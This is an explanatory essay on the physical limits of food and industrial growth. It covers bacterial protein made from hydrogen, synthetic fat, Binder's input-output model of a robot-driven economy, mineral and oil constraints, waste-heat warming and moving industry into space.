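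Leger and colleagues calculated how much bacterial protein a hectare could produce if solar panels powered the whole process, including the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Splitting water stores about 70% of the electricity's energy in hydrogen, and the bacteria store about 32% of that energy. In a sunny place, the hectare would yield 15 tonnes of protein a year, enough for more than 500 people. The same area of soya yields 1.1 tonnes, enough for about 40.

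Their figures imply that a kilogram of protein takes about 58 kilowatt-hours of electricity, two-thirds of it to make hydrogen. One person's daily protein would need less than 5 kilowatt-hours. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the factory and uses laboratory results for the growth of the bacteria, so a real factory might do somewhat worse. The advantage over soya is large enough that it would remain even if the factory did much worse.

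People can't eat large amounts of the dried bacteria untreated, because the cells contain a lot of nucleic acid (DNA and RNA). The human body turns nucleic acid into uric acid, and too much uric acid causes gout. Manufacturers have to remove the nucleic acid from food but can leave it in animal feed, because farm animals can break uric acid down.

The Finnish company Solar Foods already sells a bacterial protein powder called Solein. The company's first factory opened in 2024 and can make 160 tonnes a year, enough protein for roughly 4,000 people. The European Food Safety Authority has judged Solein safe, its first such opinion for an ingredient that microbes make from gas, according to FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods receives positive EFSA scientific opinion for novel air protein ingredient*. Customers have bought Solein in ice cream in Singapore and in protein powder in the United States.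 The Finnish government has promised €77.8 million towards a much larger factory, according to FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods secures €77.8m public funding package to advance commercial-scale Solein production*.

Leger and colleagues estimated that growing bacteria would cost $4 to $5 per kilogram of protein. Pea protein sold for about $5 and whey for $7, so bacteria might compete in protein shakes. Soymeal, the main protein in animal feed, cost only about $1. The British company ICI faced competition from soy in the 1980s. It built a huge plant to grow bacteria for feed on methanol made from natural gas, and the technology worked, but cheap soya made the product unprofitable.

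### Feeding crops in the dark

Only a few specialised microbes can live on hydrogen, but yeast, mushrooms and some algae can live on acetate, the main ingredient of vinegar, which chemists can make from carbon dioxide and electricity. In *Electro-agriculture*, Crandall, Harland-Dunaway and colleagues (2024) propose growing crops on acetate too, in dark buildings with solar panels on the roof. They calculate that making all American food this way would reduce the country's farmland by 88%.

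They also report a fourfold gain in efficiency over photosynthesis, from 2022 research in which Elizabeth Hann and colleagues grew algae, yeast and mushrooms on acetate in the dark. Nine crop plants absorbed some of the acetate's carbon but could not live on it. Crandall and colleagues explain that adult plants burn acetate and release its carbon as carbon dioxide. Germinating seeds use a different pathway that keeps the carbon, but plants switch it off once they have leaves.

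Genetic engineers would have to switch that pathway back on and get a whole plant to grow well without light before the crops assumed in the 88% figure could exist. Feeding acetate to yeast is more realistic, if acetate becomes cheap enough. *Alternative carbon sources for the production of plant cellular agriculture* gives a price of 58 cents per kilogram for ordinary acetate, made mostly from petroleum, and 42 cents for sugar, which contains slightly more energy.

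### Cultivated meat and factory-made fat

To make cultivated meat, companies take cells from an animal and grow them in a tank of nutrients. Animal cells multiply much more slowly than bacteria, and a single stray microbe can spoil a batch. David Humbird estimated in 2021 that the cells would cost about $37 per kilogram to produce, even in a large, efficient factory. Companies have won approval to sell small amounts of chicken, pork fat and salmon in the United States, while Italy and several American states have banned cultivated meat. Godfray and colleagues don't expect it to have much effect on farmland in the foreseeable future.

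Fat is a better candidate because chemists can make it without any living thing. They combine hydrogen and carbon monoxide into long chains, turn these into fatty acids and attach them to glycerol. German factories made margarine from coal this way during the Second World War, and the California company Savor now makes a butter substitute by a similar process. Sugars and proteins are harder to make because their molecules come in left- and right-handed forms and the body can generally use only one, a problem most fats avoid. Oil crops occupy about 7% of farmland, including former rainforest, so cheap synthetic fat could save valuable land. Synthetic fibres have already saved land by reducing the need for cotton.

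### The electricity for the world's protein

The world's people need about 240 million tonnes of protein a year, at 80 grams each per day. The table shows what making part of this from hydrogen and air would require.

| | A tenth of the world's protein | Half of the world's protein |
|---|---|---|
| Protein per year | 24 million tonnes | 120 million tonnes |
| Electricity per year | 1,400 TWh | 7,000 TWh |
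| Compared with world electricity use in 2025 | 5% | 24% |
| Land for solar farms | 1.6 million hectares | 8 million hectares |
| Land to grow the same protein as soya | 21 million hectares | 104 million hectares |

Producing a tenth of the world's protein this way would take nearly three times as much electricity as data centres used in 2025. Producing half would take almost twelve years of growth in solar power at the 2025 pace. That is a lot of electricity, but a world building enough solar farms for everyone to live well could supply it. Food production would then be limited by the supply of cheap power instead of fertile land.

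The land saved depends on what people stop eating. A tenth of the world's protein is roughly twice what people get from beef, so if bacterial protein replaced beef, ranchers could give up far more land than the table shows. If the bacterial protein were fed to chickens instead, a kilogram of chicken protein would take about 275 kilowatt-hours, because chickens turn only about a fifth of the protein they eat into meat. Protein provides only about 15% of the calories people need, and most of the rest would still come from fields unless synthetic fats and sugars also became cheap.

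### Taste, rules and farmers' incomes

Many people dislike the idea of eating bacteria from a tank. Leger and colleagues reply that people have long used microbes to make bread, cheese and soy sauce, and that the British company Quorn has sold fungal protein since 1985. But Quorn still has a small share of the market after four decades, so familiarity alone may not be enough to make such foods popular. Bacterial protein would probably spread faster as a cheap ingredient in sausages or noodles than as a replacement for steak.

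Regulators can delay a new food for years, and established farmers can lobby against it. Livestock farming receives about 1,200 times as much government support as novel alternatives in the EU and 800 times as much in the United States, according to an estimate cited by Godfray and colleagues. Removing that advantage would help new foods compete, but subsidies explain only part of the price difference. Conventional farmers also get sunlight for free and rarely pay for the river pollution they cause.

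The harm to farmers is harder to answer. If factories made protein cheaply, consumers would gain, but a soya grower or herder could lose their income and much of their land's value. Godfray and colleagues suggest paying farmers to store carbon and restore wildlife, using some of the roughly $750 billion governments spend on farm subsidies each year. That could work in Europe, but governments in much of Africa have little money to redirect, and a protein factory abroad would do little for hungry farming families in those countries.

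### When bacteria could undercut soya

Bacteria could compete with fishmeal at $2.50 per kilogram of protein and with soymeal at $1. At 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone costs about $2.50 per kilogram of protein, so even if the factory cost nothing, matching soymeal would require power at less than about 1.8 cents. Solar farms in the sunniest places may eventually sell power that cheaply during the day. A factory relying on that power would have to shut down at night or store hydrogen, unless it used methanol, which is easier to store.

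Output matters as much as price, because a company can sell a few hundred tonnes at a loss to attract investors. A factory that made 100,000 tonnes of dried bacteria a year and sold it to feed makers without subsidies would be strong evidence that the method works. About 370 such factories could make a tenth of the world's protein. If the price of power fell below 1.8 cents and companies still couldn't compete with soya, the likely reason would be the cost of tanks and electrolysers. Robots that built this equipment cheaply could still make the bacteria competitive.

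## How far an automated economy could grow before minerals, fuel or heat stopped it

Robots that built cheap tanks and electrolysers would need steel, copper and electricity, and so would the factories that built the robots. The fixed-factor models of automation combine all such inputs into a single quantity. In the four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) instead goes through the economy industry by industry to find how fast it could grow and what it would run short of. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and works for the American funder Coefficient Giving.

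### From purchase records to a growth rate

The US government regularly surveys what each industry buys from every other and publishes the results as input-output tables, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Other official tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to use such data to find the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

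Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines, which can work in steel mills or in workshops. In a mill, a machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. In a workshop, it makes two new machines a year, using 5 tonnes of steel for each. The economy grows fastest with 50 machines in the mills and 50 in the workshops. The mills then make 500 tonnes of steel, the workshops turn it into 100 new machines, and the number of machines doubles in a year. With 60 machines in the mills, the workshops could make only 80 new machines, and some steel would be left over. With 40 in the mills, there would be only enough steel for 80.

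If the ore gets poorer and a machine in a mill makes only 5 tonnes a year, two-thirds of the machines have to work in the mills, and the economy grows by 67% a year instead of 100%. Steelmaking is half as productive, but growth falls by only a third because the workshops are as productive as before.

Binder does the same calculation for about 400 industries, using the tables for 2017. He replaces manual workers with $30,000 robots and office workers with computing in data centres. Otherwise every industry keeps its 2017 methods.

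### Doubling in about a year

The table shows how the result changes as Binder adds costs and delays, with factories running day and night except for maintenance and other necessary stops.

| Assumption added at each step | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Labour is free and all output is reinvested | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.0 years |
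| New equipment waits a month and new buildings six months before use | 1.2 years |
| People consume about 45% of output | 2.2 years |

If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the second figure rises to 1.5 years. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

The last row assumes far more saving than is normal today. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. He expects competition between countries and companies to push saving up, since anyone who consumed more would soon fall behind. That is plausible for rival governments, but doubling every two years would still require people to give up a large share of what the machines could make for them.

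Construction and machinery would make up 37% of the fast-growing economy's output, compared with 6% in the United States today, so growth would be slower at first. In the example above, if only 10 of the 100 machines could do workshop work, they would make just 20 new machines in the first year. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from today's economy to the fast-growing one and finds that energy output would take about four years to double, then roughly two more to double again.

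In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets production methods change. Robots don't need offices, and an economy that doubles every year has little use for machines built to last thirty years. Some old methods would also become attractive, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne. With such changes, output could double every four to eight months. Binder didn't recalculate how quickly that economy would deplete its resources.

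All these figures describe what factories could do if machines could do every job and nobody delayed a project for legal or political reasons. They are much better evidence of how much growth is physically possible than of how much would occur.

### Enough oil for one more economy

Binder thinks oil is the one resource that would run short. The world has pumped about 1.57 trillion barrels, and he estimates that a third of it, about 500 billion, went into building the roads, factories and machines now in use. Building a second set would take another 500 billion barrels, and people would burn more in the meantime, for a total of 700 billion to 1 trillion. He estimates that 1.5 trillion barrels of recoverable oil remain. That is enough for one more copy of today's capital stock, but an economy five times today's size would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion.

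Binder's figure for the remaining oil looks too low, since the world's reserves alone are about 1.7 trillion barrels. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses an IEA figure of about 6.2 trillion barrels for all remaining resources. That would be enough for an economy five times as large, though much of it is heavy oil or oil shale that is expensive to extract. One reader pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and Binder agreed that his limit applies only to today's methods.

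Gas would last longer. People have used about 16% of the gas he considers recoverable, and even an economy ten times as large would leave some in the ground. Coal could support many times the present capital stock, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that avoided fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar panels and batteries take more capital to build than a gas plant with the same output. At the costs forecast for 2030, an economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in 1.5 years, compared with 1.4 years using nuclear power and 0.9 years using fossil fuels. These figures exclude construction delays and consumption. A reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough to last the night, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further, so the solar figure is optimistic for a grid built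 with present technology.

### Poorer copper ore

Copper is the common metal whose ore has declined most. Its grade, the share of the ore that is copper, was about 2% in 1900 and is about 0.5% today, so miners dig and crush about 200 tonnes of ore to get one tonne of copper. If the grade halves, they need to process twice as much ore, with roughly twice the machinery. Smelting doesn't get harder, because mines first turn the ore into a concentrate of standard quality.

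Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock with the same designs would mean mining about 800 million tonnes more, as much as people have mined in all of history. Binder used surveys of known deposits to estimate how far the ore grade would fall as the economy grew. At twice today's economy, it would fall from today's 0.5% to 0.37%, and a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital to mine as it does now. At ten times today's economy, the grade would be 0.15%, and a tonne would take 3.3 times as much (0.5/0.15).

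| Metal | Capital per tonne at 2 times today's economy | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (for magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Dysprosium is expensive because it occurs mixed with other rare-earth metals in fixed proportions. To get one tonne, a company has to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of other metals that it may not be able to sell.

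These estimates leave out new technology, substitutes and seabed mining. They come from appendices that Binder wrote with a lot of help from AI and describes as less polished than the main text. Even so, errors in them would barely change his growth rate, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much capital, the doubling time would rise from 0.88 to 0.92 years, but the same increase for oil and gas would raise it to about three years.

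The calculation could still fail for copper, because costs might not rise smoothly. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals exist in two forms, with little in between. A small share is in separate mineral grains, which miners can crush out of the rock and float to the surface of a tank. Most is single atoms trapped in the crystals of ordinary rock, and miners would have to break down the rock chemically to release them. For copper, the boundary between the two forms, called the mineralogical barrier, probably lies at a grade of around 0.1%, and below it the energy needed per tonne could jump 100 to 1,000 times. An economy that grew tenfold would come close to the barrier, and one that doubled every 1.2 years would grow that much in about four years.

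Aluminium could replace copper in wires and motors, because it is the most common metal in the Earth's crust and has no such barrier. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large, which matters in a drone but rarely in a factory.

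Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. Replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper mined worldwide each year with half that weight of aluminium would take about 170 terawatt-hours, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. Copper is therefore a weak limit on the size of an economy with plenty of power.

### Whether clean energy would run out of metal

The best-known claim of a mineral shortage comes from Simon Michaux, a mining engineer then at the Geological Survey of Finland. In reports and talks from 2021 onwards, he argued that there isn't enough metal to replace fossil fuels even once. He calculated that the first generation of equipment would need about 4.5 billion tonnes of copper and more than 900 million tonnes of lithium. The US Geological Survey's latest estimates put copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and lithium reserves at 30 million.

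Critics such as the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra replied that Michaux had assumed batteries would store four weeks of power. Nobody plans to do that, since hydrogen or backup plants could cover long calm spells much more cheaply. Storing 12 hours instead would cut the batteries needed by a factor of 56. A lithium battery needs about 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour, so 12 hours of storage for a 20 TW economy would take about 24 million tonnes, less than today's reserves.

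Michaux also compared his totals with reserves, which grow as companies explore. The US Geological Survey put the world's identified lithium resources at about 33 million tonnes in 2011 and 115 million in 2025. Geologists estimate total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes. In 2023 Seaver Wang and colleagues examined dozens of scenarios for cutting emissions and found enough reserves to build the power plants in all of them, but their study left out batteries and vehicles.

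The critics are right about the quantity of metal at 20 TW. But at 100 TW, 12 hours of storage in lithium batteries would use slightly more than all identified lithium, so manufacturers would need sodium or iron batteries as well.

Michaux's warning about how slowly mining expands has better support. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* projected that existing and planned copper mines would meet only about 70% of demand in 2035. New mines have taken an average of about 17 years to go from discovery to production. The IEA was also worried that a trade dispute could interrupt supplies, because the three largest refining countries handled 86% of the main energy minerals in 2024.

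Long delays do more harm to a fast-growing economy than poor ore does. Suppose the capital stock would grow at a rate a if new equipment started work at once, but all of it takes L years to build. The actual growth rate g is then the solution to

g = a × e^(−gL)

At Binder's rate with priced robots (a = 0.79), a one-year delay raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years, and a ten-year delay to 4.3 years. Robots could dig a mine much faster than people do, but much of the 17 years it takes to open a mine goes on exploration, finance and permits. Governments would have to approve mines far more quickly for the economy to double every year.

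### A solar power system that rebuilds itself in weeks

The final part of the series is about how much faster the energy supply could grow with better technology. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designed panels to last just one year. They are a thin plastic film, about a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary panel, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Cheap batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would carry power 1,000 kilometres.

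On his figures, this system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. If the energy and time needed to build the factories are included, it could double in 16 days. Even with factories as costly as today's, it could double in about a month.

The first materials to run short would be ones that industry now uses in small amounts:

| Material (million tonnes) | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | World reserves |
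|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 |

At 100 TW, enough to give each of 10.3 billion people more energy than the average American uses now, the system would need more caesium and iodine than today's reserves hold. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks engineers could design cells without caesium. At 1,000 TW, demand for tin and nickel would also exceed reserves, and demand for copper would come close. The panels would cover about 25 million square kilometres, a sixth of the world's land.

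A system that wears out in a year is much better suited to an economy that is still doubling than to one that has stopped growing. At 1,000 TW, robots would have to replace at least 2.5 billion tonnes of film every year, about six times the world's current annual output of plastic. This would take only about 3% of the energy the system produced, but the caesium and tin would run out unless nearly all of both were recycled.

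The design also depends on parts that nobody has made at scale. Researchers have tested the catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours, and it would have to work for a year. The 16-day figure is a limit for energy alone. Binder expects robots, vehicles and computer chips to be harder to multiply, because their supply chains are longer. His design is good evidence that physics doesn't require the year-long payback of today's panels, but it doesn't show that an economy could double in weeks.

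### Chips and gold

Several readers thought advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because chip factories are among the most complex ever built. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small fraction of the capital in a fast-growing economy, which could make up for long construction times by building more chip factories. He also conceded that a chip bottleneck might not show up in the tables, because they include chips in a larger industry. The tables average the most advanced chips with much simpler ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Chips could easily delay the economy's first few doublings, even if nothing in nature limits their supply.

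Another reader, worried about precious metals, calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. But people have already mined more than 200,000 tonnes of gold, most of which is in jewellery and vaults. Electronics companies use less than 300 tonnes a year, so this stock could supply them for centuries at that rate, or for decades in a tenfold economy. Existing stocks of silver would help less because much less of it is in vaults, but copper can do many of the same jobs.

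### When waste heat would warm the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. Even a perfectly clean energy source, such as fusion, would therefore warm the planet if people used enough of it.

Sunlight arrives at the top of the atmosphere at about 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, that is a quarter as much, and the Earth reflects about 30% of it. The sunlight it absorbs is therefore

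1,360 / 4 × 0.7 = 238 watts per square metre

Human heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which means nearly tenfold a century, heat from fuels or fusion would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in

ln(2.38 / 0.04) / ln(1.023) ≈ 180 years

By then people would be using about 1,200 TW. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1% more heat raises that temperature by about a quarter of 1%, which for Earth is 0.7°C.

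| Warming from waste heat alone | Growth of 1.4% a year | Growth of 2.3% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 290 years | 180 years | 6 years |
| 6°C | 450 years | 270 years | 9 years |
| Oceans near boiling | 670 years | 410 years | 13 years |

At ordinary growth rates, waste heat is a problem for distant generations. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would become a serious problem within a decade, probably before the world ran out of any common metal.

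The physicist Tom Murphy made the 2.3% calculation famous in 2011. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, cites his estimate that if energy use grew at this rate, people would produce as much energy as the Sun by 3410. Murphy concluded that growth in energy use has to end within a few centuries, and that economic growth can't continue for long after that.

In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) asked how long any technological civilisation could keep growing on a planet like the Earth. They took 6°C of rapid warming as a point at which much of life might collapse, and about 42°C as the point at which a planet starts to lose its water. They found that growth of 1% a year would make a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. They see collapse, slower growth and expansion into space as the possible outcomes. Their simple model leaves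 out other changes that warming would set off, so they think the real warming would be greater.

Nachtrieb and Smith make a much more alarming estimate, that the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres. But they apply that rate to all the energy the world uses, and data centres use only a small part of it. If data centres' energy use grew by 15% a year from its 2025 level of 485 TWh, it would take about 42 years to match the world's present energy use and more than a century to boil the oceans.

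### Why solar panels add less heat than fusion

A fusion plant heats the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A solar panel on the ground uses sunlight that would mostly have turned into heat anyway. It adds heat only because it is darker than the ground it covers and so reflects less light into space.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfect panel, which reflected nothing and turned all sunlight into electricity, would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplied. Real panels add more. If a panel reflects 5% of the sunlight and turns 22% into electricity, and the desert under it reflected 30%, the Earth absorbs an extra 25% of that sunlight, or about 1.1 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts. Solar panels in a bright desert therefore add about half as much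 heat as fusion for the same electricity, and panels over dark ground add even less. People could also cancel the extra heat by making other surfaces whiter.

Ground-based solar power could therefore support an economy many times larger than today's with tolerable warming, though not one whose energy use kept doubling.

### Growing on a fixed supply of energy

One can reply to Murphy that an economy can grow without using more energy. Output has long grown faster than energy use, and Daly thought medicine and music could keep improving even in a steady-state economy.

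How much efficiency can improve depends on the product. Binder notes that the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so they can't do much more than double the metal they make per unit of energy. Computing has far more room to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could do about three million times as many calculations per unit of energy before they reached a physical limit on ordinary computing. That is still only about 21 doublings. Computers that never erase information might avoid the limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

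Murphy also objected that if output kept growing while energy use stayed the same, energy would become a tiny share of the economy, and so cheap that one rich person could buy all of it. He thought this was absurd. But it would happen only if the price of energy stayed low. With a fixed supply, richer buyers would bid the price up, as they do for land in a popular city. Energy could then keep its share of a growing economy, provided that people kept inventing things worth having that needed no extra power. Murphy is right that the amount of steel and concrete can't grow forever on this planet, but his argument is much weaker against growth in the value of what people make.

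### Moving industry into space

Energy-intensive industry could also move into space, where it would have much more sunlight and could radiate its heat away directly. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Forethought estimates that solar power on the ground could raise the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold, and that collectors in space could raise it another billionfold. The estimate for the ground is generous, because it would require capturing more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, including the oceans.

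Beaming power down from space would not solve the heat problem, because the energy would still turn into heat on Earth. To keep that heat off Earth, factories would have to operate in space and send back only their products. Data centres suit this best, since their product is information. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a large group of orbiting data centres.

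Cooling in space needs a lot of equipment, although some describe it as free. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it. A flat panel at 60°C radiates at most about 1,400 watts per square metre from its two sides together, so a data centre using 1 GW would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiators. Rockets could deliver these radiators, or factories in space could make them, but for now cooling a building on Earth is much easier.

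Expanding into space would postpone the end of growth in energy use by less than the size of space suggests. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that at 15% growth a year, moving from the Earth's resources to the Sun's whole output would take only another 133 years. To keep growing after that, people would have to reach other stars, and they couldn't travel faster than light. The number of stars within reach would grow with the cube of the distance travelled, so the percentage added each year would keep falling. A civilisation that had spread 100 light-years in every direction could increase its energy supply by at most 3% a year, and one that had spread 1,000 light-years by at most 0.3%.
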